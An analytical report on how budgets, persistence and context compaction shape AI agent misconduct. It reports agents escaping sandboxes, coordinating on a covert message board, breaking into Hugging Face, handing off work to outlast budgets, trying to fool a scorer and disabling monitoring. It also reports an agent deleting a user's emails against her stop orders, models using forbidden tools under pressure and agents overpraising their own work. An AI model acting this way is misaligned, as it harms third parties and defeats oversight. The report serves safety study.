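One of OpenAI's remedies was to improve the model's memory for instructions, which removed a limit instead of adding one. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and the model stayed aligned for longer after the company trained it to remember them. In the simple model of cumulative risk, the chance of a harmful act had probably been rising with the length of the run, and better memory slowed the rise.

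Forgetting is also a fatigue-like limit, but one that caused harm. An agent that forgets a prohibition and keeps working is more like a tired lorry driver than a bored criminal who deletes his botnet. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect and doesn't say whether forgetting explains the NanoGPT entry, where the model had two conflicting instructions.

### What persistence is worth

Developers are unlikely to bring back the tendency to give up, because it hurts performance too much. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In each task, the agent had to improve a program that worked but performed poorly. The best predictor of success was whether the agent kept measuring, editing and trying again, which mattered more than the quality of its first attempt.

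Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average score of 0.68 out of 1, and the next best model scored 0.50. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored about 0.35, largely because they often stopped with plenty of time left. In one task, agents had to speed up a calculation that took 750 milliseconds. Opus 4.6 went through 44 rounds of changes in about 40 minutes and cut the time to 18 milliseconds, compared with 100 for a solution written by a person. Grok ran the evaluation script once and stopped.

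This is a correlation, and a model with better ideas has more reason to continue. Xu and colleagues also ran four of the models on 25 of the tasks in a different harness and told them not to submit the first working version. Two of the weaker models gained 0.13 and 0.20 over the standard harness, while GPT-5.4 lost 0.03. The harness changed along with the instructions, so the gains may not all come from persistence. Instructions of this kind also made GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach more pronounced, so a user who urges an agent to keep going may get both better results and more unrequested actions.

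Stopping has some benefits even for research. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes letting two other agents work on the same contest for two weeks. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, kept stopping to ask for direction despite instructions to continue, which left it idle for about 22 hours in its first run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, almost never stopped.

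Claude Code nevertheless finished slightly ahead, needing 2,930 training steps compared with Codex's 2,950. Codex sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Claude Code found one of its most useful techniques only because Prime Intellect had to restart it and it then looked at what other contestants had posted. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, boredom similarly makes people explore something else. One contest isn't enough to show that stopping helped overall, especially as Claude Code's record also drew on the method that OpenAI's model had leaked.

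### Persisting at problems and stopping at prohibitions

Ideally, an agent would keep working on a hard problem but stop when it meets a prohibition. The AutoLab results are weak evidence that an agent can do both. Only a modest share of the 302 runs that scored zero did so because the agent had broken the task's rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most violations, with five, even though its median run was only 12 steps, compared with 57 for Opus 4.6.

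The best evidence that training can separate the two comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol in three situations. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to get around the restriction.

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A second model has just refused to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
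| The environment has shown a warning or denied access | 64% | 19% |
| A forbidden shortcut is available during a nearly impossible hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, and designed the third after the Hugging Face intrusion. Astra's better behaviour doesn't seem to come from giving up sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 42.4% of a standard set of hacking tasks, compared with 30.3% for Sol. Astra also accepted refusals when it had no other way to complete the task.

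Independent results are less reassuring. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Transformer reports that, to solve a task, Astra wrote malicious code and tried to deceive people. OpenAI itself warns that a rate of zero in its tests doesn't prove the model will respect every boundary elsewhere.

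Part of the difference may come from how clear the prohibition is. In another set of simulated hacking exercises, Astra went outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. According to MindStudio, this fell to 2 of 500 when the testers made the rules more explicit. If that holds more widely, Astra has learned to stop at explicit prohibitions but is less reliable at inferring unstated ones.

Other developers have the same problem. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes the institute as saying that the agent, given a difficult objective, "kept searching for a way through". AISI accepts that its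 test design partly enabled this.

Anthropic's models have also improved, at least on a benchmark that OpenAI uses to measure harmful side effects when agents operate a computer. Claude Fable 5 caused them in 18.3% of cases and its successor, Fable 5.1, in 9.5%. Sol caused them in 22.0% and Astra in 2.4%.

Since training hasn't removed the behaviour, OpenAI still depends on monitoring its agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes extending monitoring for unauthorised behaviour to all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers. It also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there, which makes monitoring that reasoning less reliable. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI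 says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

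## The Hugging Face intrusion and the effect of larger budgets

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents budgets of different sizes, so the incident is a rare chance to compare how similar agents behaved when they could work for shorter or longer periods.

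Two accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. For the METR investigation, two METR researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### From a test to an intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off safeguards that are present in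 the versions its customers use.

The agents could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI, and since May some had used it to leave one another notes. On 4 July their activity overloaded and crashed the server. Staff investigated, found that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilt it, which erased the notes. An earlier alert had not led staff to rebuild the server. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they had traced suspicious activity to the improvised message board but decided that the tests didn't need to stop.

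The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board and a way to reach the internet. They got into Hugging Face on 11 July, using login credentials accidentally exposed online and weaknesses in the company's software. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

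Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR and Redwood said that nearly all of the agents' effort went into making their answers look legitimate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). As far as METR knows, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs and received full marks.

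This suggests one way smaller budgets might have helped. An agent that had to submit something within a few hours would probably have cheated on the test, which would have spoiled OpenAI's measurements but harmed nobody else. Many of these agents could run for days, so they had time to reason about the scorer.

### Impossible tasks

A run on an impossible task ends only when the agent gives up or runs out of budget. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, so the budget was the main limit on runs that could not succeed.

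In OpenAI's tests, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Part of that difference arises because agents that solve their tasks stop working, so they have less time to find the board or write on it. The figure therefore combines the effect of being stuck with the effect of running for longer. But an impossible task causes both, since it keeps a persistent agent running and gives it a reason to look for another way.

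According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness, which is more than the 22% of tasks that no model has solved. If both figures are right, models have given correct answers to some impossible tasks, presumably by finding the answers another way. Some of the unsolved tasks may also be possible.

Tasks of this kind had also shaped the models during training. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent worked on it for a long time and eventually tried to break through to the internet. Another agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but its interface didn't allow this. It took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI found that such probing became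 more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Giving up would have been the right response to all of these tasks. People who are bored or tired often abandon a task without knowing whether it is impossible, which wastes their effort if they were close to a solution. An agent trained never to give up this way has to work out by reasoning that a task is impossible. Many of the agents did so, and took the impossibility as a reason to cheat.

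### What the comparison of budgets establishes

OpenAI reports that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and eventually take part in the message board. The company compared participation at different levels of reasoning effort, the number of tokens a model could use on a problem. Some of these limits were far higher than those of any product it sells. Like AISI, OpenAI had lifted a fatigue-like limit to make a safety test more accurate.

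OpenAI assigned the budgets, which makes the comparison stronger than most observations of agents in ordinary use. If agents or their users had chosen how long to work, the hardest problems might have led to both the longest runs and the most cheating.

The comparison still falls well short of an experiment. OpenAI doesn't say that it assigned budgets at random, or that each level of effort had the same mix of tasks and models. Reasoning effort may also change how a model works, not just when it has to stop. A model that reasons more before each action may be better at finding a way out.

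The agents' surroundings differed too. OpenAI launched them in batches over several days. An agent that started on 8 July and stopped that afternoon could not use the main message board, because it did not exist yet, while one with a three-day budget was still running when hundreds of others were on the board. An agent that started on 11 July could find a busy board almost at once. A larger budget therefore allowed both more work and more contact with other agents, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate the two.

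Some agents did treat a large budget as a reason to take on more. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers noted in its reasoning that it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem", meaning the other agents. Another reasoned that it could do exploratory research because it had so much budget left. These remarks suggest that agents take on side projects when they have budget to spare, as people sometimes do when they have spare time, but they don't prove what caused the behaviour.

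A cleaner test would randomly assign budgets to identical agents, start them at the same time on the same tasks with no contact between them, and record when each first broke a rule. METR couldn't run this test because it had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. Larger budgets probably led to more misconduct in these tests, but the existing evidence doesn't show how much of the increase would have occurred if each agent had worked alone.

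### Comparing the result with constant risk

In the simple model of cumulative risk, participation would rise with the budget even though the risk per step, *p*, is constant, because longer runs contain more steps. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't show that agents behave worse as a run goes on.

The shape of the rise could show it. Suppose that a share *q* of agents join the board at one budget. With twice the budget, an agent stays away only if it does so in both halves of its run, so the share that join is

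1 − (1 − *q*)² = 2*q* − *q*².

If 10% join at the first budget, the model predicts 19% at twice that budget and 34% at four times, so each doubling of the budget less than doubles participation. If participation grew faster than the model predicts, *p* must have risen during the runs. Differences between agents couldn't explain the faster growth, and neither could agents finishing early, because both would slow the growth. The test requires knowing the token budget for each level of effort, which OpenAI treats as confidential.

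Other evidence suggests that *p* did rise for agents working on their own. OpenAI says that its models often turned to methods further outside the rules as they kept working. One would expect this from an agent that tries the permitted approaches first and runs out of them.

The agent that started the main message board is an example. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It first messaged other agents seven hours after discovering that it could write to the server. By then it had concluded that its task was impossible. A limit of a few hours would have ended its run before it asked for help. However, other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 created its own, so stopping it wouldn't have prevented all contact between agents.

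Once the board was busy, *p* depended much more on other agents than on the length of a run. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share then rose rapidly to more than 90%. Agents that found the board during the attack joined very quickly, so for them the danger came early.

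The constant model fails here. An agent that had to discover what the board made possible needed hours of persistence, while a latecomer needed little more than an invitation. A short budget could have stopped many of the discoverers, but it would have done much less to stop the latecomers from joining.

### A group that outlasted its members

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If that means 20,000 or more, at most 6% used the board. So many agents were running at once that the group didn't need most of them to join.

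Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a shared board. The chance that at least one does is about 86%. Under the constant model, halving every agent's budget would roughly halve its individual chance, but the group's chance would fall only to 63%. A limit on each run does little if there are many runs and one success is enough. A cap on the group's total budget would address the group's chance more directly, though it raises difficulties when agents start subagents.

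The board also allowed work to continue after an agent's budget ran out. With 20,000 agents and 898 tasks, an average of 22 agents would be working on each task, and some found others with the same task on the board. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 set up the board, a newcomer announced that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and much more budget left. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a compressed file of notes on its findings and projects.

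The newcomer became one of the group's main organisers. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed its requests on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to the newcomer. It also sent some assignments for the attack on Hugging Face, though that wasn't its main project.

This hand-over got around the budget just as saved progress gets around a limit on an attacker's run. Nobody had to restart PHASEONE10841 or raise its budget, because another agent already had the budget to continue and needed only the notes. The first agent kept working for some hours afterwards. Agents also backed up their notes on the board, because their working environments occasionally reset and wiped their memory of recent work.

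Budgets also affected which agents took risks. The group wanted to run experiments that could ruin an agent's chance of completing its task, for example by disabling the program it was supposed to attack. The newcomer appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. Such an agent had less to lose, and the others could use whatever it learned.

One agent with a small remaining budget volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently. It announced the test but never reported back, and within ten minutes other agents were warning each other not to repeat it. Another agent promised to take part in a risky experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. A fellow agent argued that the result would help hundreds of others and that its own chance of a good score was already gone. The reluctant agent seems to have agreed, though METR isn't certain it went ahead.

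In these cases the approaching limit encouraged risk. An agent with plenty of budget had a reason to protect its run, but that reason weakened as the budget ran down. The effect shouldn't be exaggerated, since some agents with large budgets also volunteered and the experiments never produced a general way to fool the scorer. But the simple model leaves out the possibility that an agent may behave differently just before a budget ends its run at a known point.

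OpenAI wiped the first board when it rebuilt the server on 6 July, but this stopped the messages only briefly. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were again exchanging messages on the server. OpenAI points out that its research model had trained while the earlier board existed. Its retrospective review also found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and a budget that ends a run doesn't remove a habit learned in training.

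### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, roughly nine hours after agents had first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning, and activity on the board fell sharply.

METR thinks the runs ended because some outside process killed them, not because their budgets ran out. Two batches of agents that started at different times were cut off together, and METR saw no messages anticipating that many budgets would end at that moment. METR inferred this without examining the ends of the transcripts, and it doesn't know what the process was.

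The stop almost certainly wasn't OpenAI's response to the attack, which the company didn't discover for another eight days. If METR is right, it wasn't a fatigue-like limit either, since it didn't depend on how long each agent had run or how much of its budget it had used. The stop seems to have reduced the harm by accident. Nobody knows how much further the coordinators would have gone without it, and activity may have declined partly because the agents had found little at Hugging Face that helped them with the scorer.

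The agents that remained could still do serious damage. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents downloaded Hugging Face's private code at 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the mass stop. Agents also took administrator control of OpenAI's package server again that morning. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems that day by cutting off the agents' access. Losing most of its members slowed the group, but the remaining agents had the credentials and tools that others had already collected.

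On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents' runs had probably ended days before.

That day, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and at 17:37 staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs, which was the first deliberate stop. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own systems. A person with the authority to stop the runs was a much better safeguard than a budget, because the person could stop all of them in response to what the agents were doing. But the runs continued until somebody understood the alert and acted on it.

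### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident includes stricter isolation of risky tests, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and tools for shutting down tests across the company by type of agent or task. It doesn't include smaller budgets. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

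The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company is judging with hindsight, and the people who received the 27 June alert let the tests continue.

Clearer instructions may improve safety more than a tighter budget. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and harness of its commercial coding agent, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. In the simple model, when *p* is small, reducing it a hundredfold offsets making the run 100 times as long. Developers could then keep the large budgets they want for difficult work.

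The same reduction may not be enough for a large group. If it had applied evenly to the 1,200 agents on the board, 12 would have remained, and one agent was enough to start the main board. OpenAI has also said it will reward models for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping. That would restore some of the benefit of giving up without making agents abandon difficult tasks they could complete.

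### The limits of the two reports

The evidence on budgets comes only from OpenAI. METR can't confirm it, because METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts came from agents selected for their connection with the board or the attack. Without transcripts from agents that weren't involved, METR can't tell whether a larger budget made an agent more likely to join. The two organisations also worked separately at the end, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

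OpenAI was investigating its own failure, and Forlini notes that its report omits the prompt it gave the agents. METR says the agents were told to use only the specified weakness, but the exact wording would still help. If the prompt also urged them to persist, like the instructions that worsened GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach, it may explain some of what looks like an effect of long runs.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the final attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR says the removals weren't important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators influenced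 some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its findings.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR warns that this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The warning matters most for the evidence about hand-overs and recruitment. The basic events are fairly well established, because METR could trace nearly all the messages it sampled to the agents that wrote them, but the importance of any single organiser is less certain.

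Critics go further and argue that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation sets its scope, can redact the result and decides whether to invite the investigators again. They would prefer investigators to have powers like those of an official air accident investigator. They also object that using a participating model to study the transcripts would fail if models were deliberately covering for one another. However, OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied more data when the first set proved incomplete, and METR's report contains much that is embarrassing to the company.

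The more important disagreement is about how unusual the incident was. OpenAI attributes it to impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents, which it calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Critics reply that only the messages were unusual. OpenAI's own report supports the critics, since OpenAI writes in it that persistence is crucial for solving complex tasks and that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Persistent agents with impossible tasks and large budgets are therefore likely to remain common.

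## An erased inbox and other failures when context runs out

Compaction now often lets an agent keep running after its context window fills up. In February 2026, an agent that had kept running this way deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to ask her first.

### Yue's inbox

Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and sending it chat messages from her phone. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction.

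At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what was going on, and within three minutes she had also written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. It seems to have had a working record of which emails to spare, but not the rule against touching any of them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it.

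Her messages probably failed for a separate reason. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command. None of her messages consisted of that word alone. Within days, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to its list of stop commands, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The harness still requires the whole message to match a listed phrase, so a longer message may again reach the model as ordinary text.

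Yue herself attributed the deletions to compaction, but two details complicate her diagnosis. Before the incident she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and she later said she might have missed something. The agent also admitted afterwards that it had violated her instruction. This is only weak evidence that the instruction was still in its context during the deletions, because an agent can produce such an admission from the user's complaint alone.

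If her diagnosis is right, the context window was an incidental limit that would have protected her if it had ended the run. She would have received an incomplete list of suggestions and kept her email. Her weeks of success on the test inbox were misleading in much the same way as OpenAI's short tests, because the agent never worked long enough for the problem to appear.

### How a summary loses a prohibition

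Suppose a harness compacts an agent's history when it reaches 80,000 tokens. A user asks the agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but to delete nothing without permission. The prohibition is about ten tokens long. Each email is about 500, so the agent reaches the threshold after reading roughly 160 emails.

The harness then prompts the model to summarise its work. The model writes that the task is to clean up the inbox, that it has reviewed 160 emails and identified 95 promotions for deletion, and that the next step is to continue. The harness replaces the old history with its standing instructions, the summary and a request to carry on. The model chooses its next action from this text alone, and nothing in it forbids deleting the 95 emails.

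The summary contains nothing plainly false and everything the agent needs to keep working. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) suggests that rules disappear because a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the rules, although it needs them to continue correctly. An agent can also recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule the user typed into a chat may exist nowhere else.

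### Rebuilding the incident

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and was told, much as Yue's agent had been, to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, using the summary prompt that Wang and colleagues believe OpenClaw used. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

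In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. In one of these, the summary misstated a request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (about 37%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because the summary still described the emails as due for deletion.

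The comparison is flawed because the message telling the agent to continue came only after compaction and may have led to some of the deletions by itself. The 100 sessions also combined 20 random starting points with five versions of that message, so they are less informative than 100 independent sessions would be.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) avoids the first problem by making the same forbidden request with and without compaction. In one scenario, a company's rule forbids email to outside addresses, and a user asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. Seven models each attempted nine such tasks three times. None broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, they took the forbidden action in 30% of attempts, compared with 47% when they had never been given a rule.

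Individual models varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of attempts after compaction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none. Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM broke the rule 7% of the time with its own summary and 53% of the time with one written by DeepSeek or Claude. GLM's good record therefore came mainly from how it summarised.

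Chen used very short summaries, which made the losses worse. The models broke the rules 28% of the time when summaries were limited to 15 words, and 7% of the time when the limit was 300. But models also broke the rule often with LangMem, a standard summarising tool: DeepSeek did so in 95% of 20 attempts and GLM in 70%.

### Which instructions disappear

Compaction usually does little harm to rules against things a model would refuse anyway. In Chen's tests, it raised violations by only 6 percentage points for tasks such as disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often refuse without any instruction, but by 50 points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit. Yue's instruction was of the second kind, since deleting promotional email is normally reasonable for an assistant.

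Salle and colleagues measured the same loss in stronger models during long programming tasks. The agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Three rules prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and deriving the new program from the old one. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to preserve constraints, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51.

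Across the models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. But part of the increase may be due to the GPT models, which lose the most rules and probably account for most of the later summaries. With the lowest compaction threshold, they compacted 15 to 28 times per run.

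These losses don't explain why agents cheated in the experiment, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the losses, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to include the rule in a summary.

Real users' sessions give a less alarming average but show the same pattern. The researchers took 44 coding sessions containing 269 user instructions and checked which of them survived the next compaction. About 81% did. The losses were uneven:

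| Type of instruction | Share lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Wang and colleagues report a far lower survival rate, averaging 17% across their main tests. Those tests were harsher because most of the summarising models were small and many of the long histories joined separate conversations, an average of 128 in one dataset. A rule from the first conversation had little to do with the last, so a summariser might reasonably have treated it as out of date. The results from real sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary use, but they still show a serious failure, with more than a third of prohibitions lost at a single compaction.

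### Goals last longer than rules

A tired person may forget both the task and the rules, but an agent can mostly still do the task after compaction. In Salle and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted the history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But on a test of reproducing machine-learning papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 when the threshold was 260,000 or more.

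Developers who look only at such scores could conclude that compaction is harmless, because an agent that has lost a prohibition can finish the task as well as before, and sometimes faster.

Models can also become less likely to follow instructions that are still in the context. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), whom Salle and colleagues cite, found that models perform worse as their input grows, even when it contains the information they need. Chen cites Gamage (2026), who found that as a conversation gets longer, models become less likely to obey prohibitions but keep following instructions to do something. OpenAI's work on training models to remember instructions, described earlier, addresses the same problem.

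This gradual weakening doesn't explain the two experiments on compaction. Wang and colleagues' agent deleted nothing while its context grew to 100,000 tokens. In one of Chen's tests, GLM obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when a summary left it out, and never after Chen put it back.

### Hurrying before the context runs out

Some models change their behaviour before the context window is full. In 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried and cut corners when it estimated that its context was nearly full. Anthropic found that the model wrapped up work too early as it neared its own estimate of the limit, a tendency known as "context anxiety". Of these cases, this one most resembles felt fatigue, although the behaviour doesn't show that the model feels anything.

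Whether a model rushes depends on how much space it believes it has left, so a model that underestimates this may rush when it has plenty. Rushing shortens the run by lowering the quality of the work at the end. The agent may not tell the user about this, because Anthropic also found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre.

Compaction alone didn't solve the problem, because the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still behave as if it were running out of space. Anthropic instead used context resets. The harness ended the agent's session, started a new agent with an empty context and gave it a written account of the work so far and the next steps. This worked, but it made the harness more complicated and used more time and tokens. A reset also works only if the written account contains everything the new agent needs, so it can lose a prohibition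 just as compaction can.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly didn't hurry, so the resets became unnecessary and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the episode to argue that developers should keep questioning the assumptions about models that they build into their harnesses, because those assumptions go out of date.

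The evidence on later models is thinner. In *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic reports that Cognition now trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, which would be difficult with a model that rushed to finish. But this is a customer story published by the seller, and it doesn't measure hurried work. Early stopping in general hasn't disappeared. When Salle and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and other 2026 models on reproducing papers, their harness sent the agent a message each time it stopped early, saying it had plenty of time left.

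### Deadlines and scarce resources

Hurrying can lower the quality of an agent's work, but pressure might also lead the agent to do something it knows is forbidden. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,874 simulated tasks involving computer security, biology, chemistry and AI systems that spread or protect themselves. In each task, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one. It is told that either would complete the task, that the harmful one is forbidden, and what damage the harmful one would do.

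The safe tool always returns an error. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool, which is the only one that works. It first has up to 12 turns without pressure, then receives up to 12 increasingly forceful messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. In the series about time, for example, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away. Other series concern money, scarce computing resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of more power, and weaker supervision.

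Across 12 models, agents used the harmful tool in an average of 18.6% of tasks without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. When the researchers gave the tool an innocent-sounding name but left the warnings in place, the average under pressure was 64.2%. The models identified using the tool as prohibited in more than 99% of cases, so confusion about the rules doesn't explain these results.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate pressure, because the agents under pressure also had up to 13 times as many turns. Under the simple model of cumulative risk, if a share *q* of agents use the harmful tool during the first 12 turns and the risk stays the same, the extra turns alone would raise that share to 1 − (1 − *q*)¹³ after 13 periods of 12 turns.

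| Model | Without pressure | With pressure | Predicted from extra turns alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | >99% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the prediction. Its risk must have risen during the run, whether from the pressure or from repeated failure. The extra turns could account for the whole increase in the others, but pressure may still have affected them. The prediction is too high if some tasks tempt a model much more than others, and some models made up to 90% or more of their harmful choices right after a new message. A fairer comparison would be with agents that were sent 12 neutral messages asking them to continue.

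The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks are artificial, since few real tools fail every time while a forbidden alternative is available. The pressure also came from messages about scarcity rather than actual limits. Still, agents in the Hugging Face intrusion took risks when their budgets were nearly gone, and Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour because of its assumptions about its context. Telling an agent that it is running out of time or space may therefore have a downside, even if the aim is only to make it finish on schedule.

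### Stopping a run or degrading it

In the simple model of cumulative risk, a budget mainly reduces the number of steps, *n*. Compaction instead increases *n*, and can increase the risk per step, *p*, by removing a rule. In Chen's tests of repeated compaction, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% after four rounds.

A context window is therefore a crude safeguard if the run ends when it fills up. If the agent compacts its context instead, it can lose the user's own instruction, which is a better safeguard. The difference matters most when the agent can do something irreversible and nobody is watching. If the agent is only writing a draft, the user may just have to correct it.

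Ending the run can also cause harm, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a set of files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. The practical question is how the agent can continue without losing the rules.

### Keeping the rules outside the summary

Asking the summariser to be more careful helps only a little. Salle and colleagues' request already mentioned constraints. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt that focused specifically on constraints, but fewer than 40% of them were kept in the hardest dataset. Marking the rule as important or repeating it also helped, but neither reliably preserved it.

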